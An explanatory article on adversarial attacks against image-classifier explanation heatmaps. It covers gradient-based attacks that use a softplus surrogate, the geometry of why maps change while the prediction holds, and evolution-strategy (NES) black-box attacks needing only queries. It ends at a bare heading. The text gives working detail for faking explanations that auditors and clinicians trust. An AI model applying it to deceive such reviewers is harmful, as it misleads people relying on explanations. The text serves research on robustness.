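# Black-box attacks on AI explanations using evolution strategies, and the access they need

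## Explanation maps and what it means to attack one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to show people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually a heatmap over the image, in which the brightest pixels counted most towards the answer. A doctor can use the heatmap to check whether a diagnosis rests on the tumour or on a smudge in the corner of the scan. An attack on an explanation deliberately changes the heatmap while the classifier's answer stays the same, typically by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. The first such attacks needed access to the model's internals. Later ones use evolution strategies, which are search methods that try random variations and move towards the better ones. These attacks need only what the system returns when someone submits an image.

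### The classifier and the map

A classifier f takes an image x, an array of pixel values, and returns K numbers, one for each class it can recognise. The raw numbers are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "truck" become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

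Let g be the explanation method. It takes the same image and returns an explanation map, an array that scores each pixel's influence on the model's output. Most methods explain the logit of one class at a time, normally the predicted class. The map depends on the model as well as the image, so two classifiers with different weights will usually yield different maps for the same image.

Nobody has a correct map to compare these with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, argue that every method builds in assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings). Different methods disagree even without an attack, so to show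 an attack, one has to hold the method fixed and compare two maps from the same g.

### How the methods compute their maps

Gradient, the earliest of the derivative-based methods, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂x. A large value means a tiny change in that pixel would change the score a lot. The method is known to miss important pixels where the score has flattened out, because their derivatives can be near zero. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. For a linear model this gives each pixel's exact contribution, but for a deep network the products need not add up to the score.

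Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output through the layers to the image, by setting negative components to zero at each non-linear step. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, the maps looked much the same as before. Maps that depend so little on the weights are poor evidence of what the network learned.

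Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the neurons above it, and the total stays the same at every layer. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as an average image. The resulting contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. Integrated Gradients also uses a reference. It averages the derivative over a series of images that run from the reference to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real image and the reference.

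Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. The method averages the derivative of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and keeps the positive values. The result is stretched to the size of the image and marks a region rather than individual pixels.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Each runs a backward pass through the weights, and LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM also use the activations of inner layers.

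LIME only needs to query the model. It makes many copies of the image with different parts masked, submits them to the model, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value of game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature joins a set of others, over all possible sets. A pixel cannot be absent from an image, so the user has to choose what to put in its place, and the choice affects the scores. One version, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular weighting and no penalty on complexity. It also only queries the model, though some other variants of SHAP use the model's internals.

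### The three conditions

Take an original image x, a second image x_target, and an altered version of the first, x_adv. The explanation the attacker wants, the target map, is g(x_target). Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the evolution-strategy attack AttaXAI, ask for three things at once:

1. f(x_adv) ≈ f(x): the model's output hardly changes.
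2. g(x_adv) ≈ g(x_target): the explanation comes close to the target map.
3. x_adv ≈ x: the altered image looks like the original.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, an attack that uses the model's gradients. It alters a photograph of a dog, with the explanation map of a cat photograph as the target. The altered picture still looks like the dog, and the classifier's output is nearly unchanged, but the heatmap is now close to the cat photograph's.

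Dropping any of the conditions makes the task much less interesting. Without the first, the model's decision could change, and the new explanation might be a fair account of the new decision. Without the second, the attacker could simply scramble the map instead of having to produce a chosen explanation. Without the third, the attacker could submit a different dog photograph.

The first condition is stricter than keeping the same label, because it covers all K outputs. An attack that lowered the dog's probability from 0.88 to 0.51 would keep the label but fail the condition. Neither paper sets a numerical threshold for the ≈ signs, so whether an attack counts as a success depends partly on how close a match one requires.

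### The first attacks

The idea goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's 2017 preprint *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which the AAAI conference published in 2019. They were worried about medical uses, where a clinician may take a biopsy from the region that a pathology model marks as the reason for a cancer diagnosis. The model should not mark a different region in an almost identical image with the same diagnosis. They looked for the perturbation δ that changes the map most without changing any pixel by more than ε or changing the predicted label.

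The search took up to 300 small steps, each following the gradient of a measure of how much the map changed. One variant lowered the scores of the k highest-ranked pixels. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third raised the scores inside a region chosen beforehand, and in one example this shifted the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

They tested the first two variants on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with maps from the Gradient method, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Both variants changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The label never changed, because the procedure returns only images that keep it. They reported only examples for the region variant, not averages.

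Two explanation maps can look alike to a person even when few of their highest-scoring pixels match. Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after a change to the image. Random noise with ε = 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255) cut that overlap to below 30% on average, but they observed that it left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The shift in a map's centre of mass tracked visible change better, and the deliberate attacks also did much more than noise by that measure.

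Ghorbani and colleagues thought this did not mean that the explanation methods are broken. The Gradient method correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, both before and after the perturbation. That sensitivity changes quickly from one image to its near neighbour, which is a property of the network. A linear model's gradient, by contrast, is the same weight vector at every input, so no perturbation can change its Gradient map.

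To explain why deep networks differ, they start with a linear score passed through a single non-linear function. In this model, a small perturbation can change the importance scores by a relative amount that grows with the number of pixels. But every score changes by the same factor, so the normalised map stays the same. Redistributing importance among pixels takes a more complicated network. In such networks, they found that the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be orthogonal to the one that most disturbs the prediction, which leaves room to change the explanation without changing the prediction much.

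### Kinds of attack

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this earlier work as untargeted, because it changes the map without aiming for a result specified in advance. A targeted attack has to reproduce a given map. Ghorbani and colleagues used "targeted" more loosely for their region variant, which fixes where importance should go and leaves the rest of the map free. In the stricter sense, a targeted attack is one that meets the second condition above.

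Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters and in what happens to the prediction. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts them by these differences into the following main types.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input | Stays | Changes |
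| Model manipulation | The model's weights | Stays | Changes |
| Adversarial model | The whole model, for a substitute | Stays | Changes |
| Data poisoning by biased sampling | The data behind the explanation | Stays | Changes |
| Backdoor, "fooling" | Model and input | Stays | Changes |
| Backdoor, "red herring" | Model and input | Changes | Changes |
| Backdoor, "full disguise" | Model and input | Changes | Stays |

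A backdoor is a hidden response that the attacker builds into the model and triggers with a pattern in the input. The survey describes a case in which Viering and colleagues altered a network so that a sticker on the picture changed its Grad-CAM map, while the network still recognised an otter. Attacks on the model and attacks on the input suit different attackers. Someone who owns a discriminatory model and faces an audit can swap in a substitute that shows no bias on the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP generate, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated. An outsider who can only submit images is limited to the attacks in the first row of the table.

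Input attacks can also change the prediction while keeping the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that makes a time series classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker, while the explanation still fits the original class. An auditor who treats a stable, plausible explanation as a sign of a sound decision would accept the wrong label. The harm is different in the example of the dog with the cat's map, where the decision is unchanged but the explanation for it is false.

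Baniecki and Biecek tabulate 25 works and list nine under adversarial examples, but not all nine fit the definition. For example, the survey includes an attack by Zhang and colleagues, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classifies that attack as one that changes the prediction and keeps the explanation.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read what the system returns. A query is one submitted input together with the scores and explanation returned for it.

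"Black-box" here describes what the attacker can see, not how the system computes the explanation. A hospital's server may run LRP, which needs every weight in the network, but send back only a label and a heatmap. The system is then a black box to the person who uploaded the scan. Conversely, someone who holds all the weights may attack LIME, which uses none of them. The terms can be confusing because the literature also applies them to explanation methods. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for example, uses "white-box explanation" for methods that look inside the model and "black-box explanation" for methods that do not.

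The term "black-box" also covers attackers with very different access. In *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that researchers use it both for a service that returns only a label and for one that returns the full gradient for each input. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface reveals. For a linear model, a single gradient is the complete set of weights. For a deep network, one Gradient map reveals much less, and it is not enough to run the search that Ghorbani and colleagues used, which follows the derivative of the map itself.

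## How gradient attacks change an explanation, and why they need the model's internals

Dombrowski and colleagues gave the dog photograph the cat's heatmap using gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. Training changes the network's weights, but this attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels instead. The attacker defines a loss, a number that gets smaller as the image gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker then works out how each pixel affects the loss and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.

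### The loss and the descent

With f for the classifier and g for the explanation method, the loss is

L(x_adv) = ‖g(x_adv) − g(x_target)‖² + γ ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖²

In the original paper, g stands for the network and h for the map. The first term sums the squared differences between the current map and the target map over all pixels. The second term does the same for the classifier's K outputs. The constant γ sets the weight of a change in the output relative to an error in the map.

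The search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the target map g(x_target) once, and start with x_adv equal to the original image x.
2. Compute the map and the outputs for x_adv, and from them the loss.
3. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel of x_adv, and subtract a small multiple of it from the image.
4. Clamp the image, which means moving any pixel value outside the valid range back to the nearest valid value.
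5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The loss has no term for the third condition, that the altered image should look like the original. The search stays close to the original dog image because it starts there and takes small steps. In the experiments, the map error had a weight of 10¹¹ because the squared errors are so small. Dombrowski and colleagues normalise each map to sum to one, so a typical pixel in a 224 × 224 image has a value of about 0.00002, and squaring an error of that size gives less than a billionth.

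### Why the second derivative vanishes

Step 3 runs into trouble. With the Gradient method, the map is already a derivative, g(x) = ∂f_k/∂x, where f_k is the logit of the predicted class k. To find out how the map error depends on the pixels, one has to differentiate again:

∂/∂x_adv ‖g(x_adv) − g(x_target)‖² = 2H (g(x_adv) − g(x_target))

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f_k. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel j's score in the map changes as pixel i changes.

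Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, max(0, z), as the non-linear step between layers. A ReLU unit is either off, with slope 0, or on, with slope 1. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of the image, w·x + b, and its Gradient map stays constant at w. So H is zero almost everywhere, and the first term of the loss has zero gradient. The second term also has zero gradient at the start, because the output hasn't changed and the term is already at its minimum, so gradient descent would leave the image unchanged.

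Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x) = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) + max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At the point (0.700, 0.714), only the first unit is on. The output is 1.00 and the Gradient map is (0.71, 0.71), so both inputs count equally. At (0.707, 0.700), less than 0.02 away, both units are on. The output is still 1.00, but the map is now (1.41, 0), so the second input doesn't count. An attacker at the first point who wants the second map needs only a small change to the input. But every entry of the Hessian is zero at the first point, so the derivatives don't show which direction to move.

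The obstacle is less severe for some methods. In Gradient × Input, the pixel values appear directly in the map, so part of the map's derivative remains nonzero, but that part only describes how each pixel's score scales with the pixel's own value. LRP's rules don't explicitly depend on the second derivative of the ReLU.

It also matters which output the map explains. A logit is linear as long as no unit switches, but the softmax function is curved. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula for the Hessian of the training loss, which comes after the softmax, so this Hessian can be nonzero even in a ReLU network. This curvature probably wouldn't make the attack work. Until a unit switches, the gradient of a class probability is a mixture of the same K weight vectors, one per class, and a map from another photograph will hardly ever be such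 a mixture.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The remedy is to run the search on a slightly different network. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLUs with

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus looks like the ReLU with its corner rounded off. The gap between the two is largest at z = 0, where it equals (log 2)/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.007 for β = 100. Softplus has a slope that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and a second derivative that is positive everywhere and reaches its maximum of β/4 at z = 0.

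In the two-unit network with β = 10, the map at (0.700, 0.714) becomes (1.04, 0.37), which lies between the two ReLU maps. The map now changes gradually as the point moves, so the Hessian is no longer zero and gradient descent can move the point across the corner.

If β is small, the copy's maps may look quite different from the original network's, but if it is large, the second derivative is again close to zero except in a narrow band around z = 0. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by starting at β = 10 and multiplying it by the same small factor at every step until it reached 100, though they say the attack works without this. For DenseNet-121, another network they attacked, they went from 30 to 300 because at lower values the softplus maps didn't resemble the ReLU maps.

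The attack succeeds only if the altered image fools the original ReLU network. The search runs on a copy of that network, and an image that works on the copy may not work on the original. After the last step, the attacker submits the image to the original network and judges the attack by that network's explanation map and outputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues had already met the same obstacle and used the same replacement, described in a footnote to their algorithm. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes a variant that smooths the ReLU's gradient during the backward pass. In 2020, Wang and colleagues called the replacement a common technique. The experiments in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) avoid the problem because their models are trained with softplus activations. This makes the attack easier to run, but the results are less informative about ordinary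 ReLU networks.

### The experiment

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a pre-trained convolutional network, using photographs from ImageNet. They made 100 runs for each of six explanation methods. In each run they drew two test images at random, took the target map from one and altered the other. The methods were Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which runs an ordinary backward pass after multiplying the weights by patterns learned from training images. The attack ran for 500 iterations per image on Integrated Gradients and 1,500 on the other methods.

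The predicted class stayed the same in every run. The network's output also typically changed very little, with a median distance of around 0.001 between the old and new output vectors for every method.

They compared the new maps with their targets, and the altered photographs with the originals, using three measures: mean squared error, the Pearson correlation between pixel values, and the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of two pictures. Both comparisons showed a close resemblance on all three measures. They also checked the results by eye and put all the runs online. They set no threshold for success, so there is no success rate. Because the pairs were random, nobody could pick easy targets, which makes the result more convincing than the dog and cat example alone.

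There is less evidence beyond VGG-16 on ImageNet. The paper reports comparable results for ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 with the Gradient method, after 2,000 to 4,000 iterations. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, it shows two examples of attacks on LRP.

### Why the map can swing while the output stands still

One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already presented a targeted attack, but found the theoretical part very useful. That part uses differential geometry to explain how the explanation map can change so much when the model's output doesn't.

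If the score of the predicted class is height in a landscape, the Gradient map points straight uphill. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends. Turning that direction by 90 degrees takes a long walk on a broad, round hill, but can take just one step at a sharp corner in the contour.

An image can also move in far more directions than a point on a landscape can. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so keeping every class score fixed rules out at most 1,000 directions for a very small step. That leaves more than 149,000 directions in which the image can move without changing the output.

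Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues limits how fast the map can turn. Let S be the surface of all images that have the same score for the predicted class. Let n(x) be the Gradient map scaled to length one, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels as it was. For two nearby points p and p₀ on S, in a network with softplus activations,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

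Here d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path on S between the two points. λ_max is the largest curvature of S in the neighbourhood, which is the fastest that the normal n turns per unit of distance. A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r, so moving a distance of 0.1 along a sphere of radius 0.1 turns the normal by one radian, or about 57 degrees. The constant C depends on the network's weights.

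The proof starts with the second derivative of the softplus function, which can't exceed a fixed multiple of β. The Hessian of the whole network therefore can't exceed β times a constant that depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. The curvature of S is the Hessian, restricted to directions along S, divided by the length of the gradient. The theorem assumes that this length never falls below some positive number, so the curvature is bounded too. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the shortest path from p to p₀ gives the bound.

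The bound is an upper limit and doesn't prove that an attack exists. Two vectors of length one can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem rules nothing out once βC · d(p, p₀) exceeds 2. The bound leaves an attacker more room when the surface curves sharply or the path along it is long. That path can be long even when two images look alike, because two points on a folded surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The bound also shrinks as β falls, which makes smoothing a possible defence.

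Theorem 1 covers only Gradient maps of softplus networks. As β goes to infinity, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound for the ReLU networks attacked in the experiments. It also doesn't apply to LRP or the other propagation methods, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for them because the attack worked on them too.

It also assumes that the score stays exactly constant, whereas a real attack moves it slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2020 paper. They show that the unscaled map changes by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of any path between the two images. They derive a separate bound for fully connected ReLU networks, this time assuming constant output. In these networks, the map changes only where the path crosses a corner, and the bound depends on the number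 of corners crossed and the sizes of the weights.

Sarpong and Commey write in their 2026 survey that in a ReLU network, the prediction is piecewise linear but the attribution is piecewise constant, as in the two-unit network above. Their formal version is that for typical images, some perturbation no larger than ε changes the prediction by an amount at most proportional to ε but changes the map by at least C, where C can be arbitrarily large. They present this as a summary of the two earlier attack papers and don't prove it themselves.

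That version is too strong. It includes Grad-CAM, which neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues attacked. C also can't be arbitrarily large for the Gradient map of a given ReLU network. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so its Gradient map takes finitely many values, and the difference between any two of them is bounded.

### The access this takes

An attacker needs white-box access because each step of the search propagates derivatives back through the network. They also need the code and settings of the explanation method, since the derivatives also pass through it. For Integrated Gradients, Dombrowski and colleagues used an all-zero reference image and 30 points along the path. An attacker who guessed a different reference would be optimising a different explanation map. For Pattern Attribution, the attacker would also need the learned patterns.

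Attackers also need to swap the activation functions in their copy of the model, which they couldn't do through a service that only returns Gradient maps.

The attacker doesn't need to change the target system, or even contact it until the altered image is ready. The computation is also manageable because the loss uses only the product of the Hessian with a single vector, rather than the full Hessian, which would have about 22.7 billion entries for one VGG-16 input. Software can compute this product with one extra backward pass, as Dombrowski and colleagues note in the 2020 paper. A complete attack takes a few thousand steps on the attacker's own machine, compared with a budget of 50,000 queries for AttaXAI.

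An attacker without the weights can still compute the loss, because both of its terms use only outputs and maps. A system that returns scores and explanations supplies these for any image submitted to it, including x_target. But the attacker does not have the gradient of the loss.

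## How an evolution strategy finds a direction from scores alone

An attacker who can compute the loss but not its gradient can use an evolution strategy, which changes all the pixels at once, at random, and uses the resulting losses to work out which way to move. A simpler method is to change one pixel value slightly at a time and check whether the loss goes up or down, but this takes 150,528 queries for a single step on a 224 × 224 colour image. It would also achieve very little against the Gradient map of a ReLU network, because a tiny change usually leaves the map exactly as it was, so the evolution strategy makes larger changes.

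### From random candidates to a gradient

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. The classic version makes a batch of slightly altered copies of a solution, keeps the best, and alters those to produce the next batch. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) describes such procedures as powerful but not derived from first principles. It presents natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that keep a probability distribution instead of a set of solutions. Each round shifts the distribution so that its samples score better on average.

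In an attack on an image x with d pixel values, the distribution is a Gaussian centred on x. A candidate is z = x + σe, where e contains d independent draws from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the typical change to each pixel value. One round goes like this:

1. Draw n candidates.
2. Submit each one and compute its loss L from the scores and the explanation map that come back.
3. Combine the n losses into an estimate of how the average loss changes as x moves.
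4. Move x a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.

The third step needs some mathematics. Let π(z|x) be the density of the Gaussian. The average loss is

J(x) = ∫ L(z) π(z|x) dz

The image x appears only in π, so differentiating J with respect to x means differentiating π and leaving L alone:

∇J(x) = ∫ L(z) ∇π(z|x) dz

This is still an integral over all possible images, and sampling can only estimate averages. The chain rule for the logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π/π, turns it into one. Replacing ∇π with π ∇log π gives

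∇J(x) = E[ L(z) ∇log π(z|x) ]

where E is the average over candidates drawn from the Gaussian. Wierstra and colleagues call the sampled version of this the search gradient. It requires the derivative of the attacker's own sampling distribution, which the attacker knows exactly, and only the values of the loss.

For the Gaussian, log π is −‖z − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which equals e/σ. With n samples, the estimate becomes

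∇J(x) ≈ (1/(nσ)) Σ L(x + σeᵢ) eᵢ

The evolution strategy multiplies each random direction by the loss it led to, then adds up the results. Directions that led to high losses get the most weight in the sum, so subtracting a small multiple of the sum from the image moves the image away from those directions.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) popularised this form in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to train neural networks that control simulated robots and play Atari games, so their candidates were sets of network weights rather than images. The candidates in a round don't depend on one another, so many processors can evaluate them at the same time, and an attacker can submit a whole round of queries at once. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans, Ho and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, compared with about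 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. Tamam and colleagues based AttaXAI on NES and singled out this form as particularly useful for their problem.

### Mirrored pairs

The formula is right on average, but an estimate from a small sample can be far from the true gradient. Suppose the loss is 4 everywhere near x. The true gradient is zero, but the estimate is 4/(nσ) times the sum of the random directions, which is almost never exactly zero.

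Subtracting the current loss L(x) from every candidate's loss removes a random error from the estimated direction without changing the expected result. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) calculates this error, which is proportional to the current loss and shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of samples.

Salimans and colleagues cancel the constant part by testing every direction both ways. For each e they also try −e, which with m pairs gives

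∇J(x) ≈ (1/(2mσ)) Σ [L(x + σeᵢ) − L(x − σeᵢ)] eᵢ

This costs 2m queries. If the two losses in a pair are equal, the pair contributes nothing.

### Moving on a staircase

A network with one input is enough to show why the method works where ordinary gradient descent gets stuck. Let

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1)

Its slope, which is its Gradient map, is 0 for x below 0, 1 for x between 0 and 1, and 3 for x above 1. Suppose the attacker starts at x = 0.8 and wants a slope of 3. Leaving out the output term, the loss is the squared difference between the current slope and 3, so it is 9 for x below 0, 4 for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x above 1. Because the loss is constant within each region, its gradient at x = 0.8 is 0, and gradient descent doesn't move.

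If the strategy draws candidates around x = 0.8 with σ = 0.2, about 84% of them land on the step where the loss is 4, and about 16% land beyond x = 1, where it is 0. The average loss is therefore about 3.37. If the centre moves slightly to the right, more candidates land beyond 1 and the average falls. The gradient of the average loss with the centre at 0.8 is about −4.84.

A single pair gives a very rough estimate of that number. With e = 1.5, the two points are x = 1.1 and x = 0.5, their losses are 0 and 4, and the estimate is (0 − 4) × 1.5/(2 × 0.2) = −15. With e = 0.5, the points are 0.9 and 0.7, both losses are 4, and the estimate is 0. About 32% of pairs reach past the corner at x = 1, and each of these gives −10 or lower. Nearly all the other pairs give 0, and the average over all pairs is −4.84.

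With a learning rate of 0.02 and the exact averaged gradient, the first step moves x from 0.8 to about 0.90, and the second moves it to about 1.04, where the slope is 3, as the attacker wanted.

NES minimizes the loss averaged over Gaussian noise, rather than the loss itself. This average is smooth even when the loss changes in steps. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with a Directional-Gaussian-Smoothing Evolution Strategy* (2020) calls it well known that the smoothed function is always differentiable, even if the original is not. Salimans and colleagues describe their objective as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original.

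NES avoids the problem of the vanishing second derivative without needing a softplus copy of the network. It smooths the loss by querying the original network at many points, so the explanation maps it matches are the ones the target system returns.

In this example, f rises from 0.8 to about 1.11 during the two steps, because a single input can't reach a new slope without changing the output. Two inputs are enough to avoid most of this rise. In the earlier two-unit network, the corner between the two maps is the line x₁ = x₂, and the averaged map error falls most steeply at right angles to it. Moving in that direction keeps x₁ + x₂ constant, so the first unit's output doesn't change. Going from (0.700, 0.714) to (0.708, 0.706) replaces the map completely but raises the network's output by only about 0.001. An image can change in far more ways while keeping the output nearly constant.

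An evolution strategy follows the slope of a function's average over a cloud of points. Traditional finite differences instead measure the slope at a single point by comparing the function's values a tiny step apart. At x = 0.8 on the staircase, a finite difference with a step of 0.001 gives 0, however often one repeats it. Some authors describe evolution strategies as a way to approximate the ordinary gradient by finite differences, but Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) dispute this description in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*.

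*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* is compatible with this account. Its proof uses differences between the centre and randomly drawn candidates, which can be far away. An evolution strategy becomes equivalent to traditional finite differences only when σ is very small.

### Choosing σ

In the staircase example, the gradient of the averaged loss also depends heavily on σ. The table gives this gradient at x = 0.8 for different values of σ.

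| σ | Candidates beyond x = 1 | Gradient of the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | practically none | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.003% | −0.011 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | −2.16 |
| 0.2 | 16% | −4.84 |
| 0.4 | 31% | −4.20 |
| 1 | 42% | −3.01 |

With σ = 0.05, only about one candidate in 32,000 crosses the corner, so an attacker making a realistic number of queries would find nothing. With σ = 1, nearly half of the gradient comes from the other corner, at x = 0. Both corners push in the same direction in this example, but they may not in an image, where a wide cloud will mix the effects of many corners that have little to do with the map near x.

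Lehman and colleagues found problems with wide clouds in simple two-dimensional landscapes. In one, fitness rose along a path that gradually narrowed. With σ = 0.12 the search stalled because moving further would have put too many candidates off the path, while searches with a smaller σ got further. Another landscape was a doughnut with a hole of zero fitness in the middle. With σ = 0.16 the search settled with its centre in the hole, because that position gave the best average over the surrounding ring.

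This matters because an attacker has to submit a single image, and a low average loss across the cloud doesn't guarantee a low loss for the image at its centre. The attacker can check that image with one more query, and can also keep the best candidate from any round.

The averaging can help too. Lehman and colleagues also trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, and those trained with an evolution strategy tolerated random changes to their weights much better than equally good ones from a genetic algorithm or a gradient-based method. An altered image found with a fairly large σ might likewise keep its false explanation when someone adds a little noise to it, although the experiment tested noise in weights, not in images.

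NES can also adjust σ during the search. The same derivation, with σ in place of x, gives

∂J/∂σ ≈ (1/(nσ)) Σ L(x + σeᵢ) (‖eᵢ‖² − d)

The squared length of e is d on average. If the candidates that landed further out than usual had lower losses, the sum is negative and the update widens the cloud. On the staircase with σ = 0.2, the derivative is about −4.83 at x = 0.8, so σ grows and more candidates get past the corner. At x = 1.3, the derivative is about +3.89 and σ shrinks, because a wider cloud would only add candidates from the wrong side of the corner.

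Wierstra and colleagues warn that these plain gradients are unstable. The typical step is proportional to 1/σ, so as the search nears a minimum and σ shrinks, the steps become huge and carry it away again. They ran the plain method 1,000 times on z², with ten samples per round and a small learning rate, and the median run still failed to locate the minimum precisely.

The remedy is the natural gradient, which gives NES its name. It limits each step by how much the distribution changes rather than how much its parameters change. Moving the centre by 0.1 barely changes a Gaussian with σ = 10, but it shifts one with σ = 0.01 by ten standard deviations. NES measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. For the Gaussian used here, this means multiplying the gradient for the centre by σ² and the gradient for σ by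 σ²/(2d), so the steps shrink as σ does.

If σ stays fixed, the factor σ² is a constant that the learning rate can absorb. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) notes that the natural and plain gradients coincide in this case. Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting it.

AttaXAI's published pseudocode does adapt σ, and it uses the plain gradient for both updates. For a large image, though, all the candidates in a round lie at almost the same distance from x. When d is 150,528, the length of e is about 388 and typically varies by only 0.7, less than 0.2%. The losses used to update σ therefore provide very little information about whether a larger or smaller distance would be better.

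### The price of 150,528 dimensions

The high dimension is an even bigger problem for the direction itself. Suppose the loss is approximately linear near x, with gradient g. A mirrored pair then gives (g·e)e, the slope along e multiplied by e. Averaging n such results recovers g, plus an error in every direction at right angles to it. In each of those directions the error is about ‖g‖/√n. That is small, but there are d − 1 of them, and together they add up to an error of length about ‖g‖√(d/n). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

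√(n/(n + d))

For n = 50 pairs and d = 150,528, the cosine is 0.018, an angle of about 89 degrees. The error is 55 times as long as the useful part of the step. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take around 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 queries, for one step, which is twice as many queries as AttaXAI allowed for a whole attack.

The search can still make progress. The part of each step along the gradient has its full size, and the part at right angles to the gradient wouldn't change the loss if the loss were linear. The errors in different rounds are also independent, so they partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 25,000 pairs spread over many small steps would produce a total movement whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.38. In practice, the loss is curved and the gradient changes along the way, so the steps have to be small.

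*Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) also says that the mirrored estimator has high variance and scales poorly with dimension. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension for general non-smooth problems. But they argue that difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that affect the result, rather than on the number of parameters. For example, duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. In practice, they got slightly better results with larger networks.

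Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) also give some reason for optimism in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they measured the correlation between the evolution strategy's gradients and those of stochastic gradient descent, and reached 99% accuracy with the evolution strategy.

These arguments only partly apply to images. A network's weights can end up far from where they started as long as the network works, but an attacker needs the altered image to look like the original. Movement in directions that don't affect the loss still adds noise to the image, and the loss has no term that would remove it. A low intrinsic dimension may therefore make it easier to match the target map without making the change any harder to see.

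### Better-spread samples

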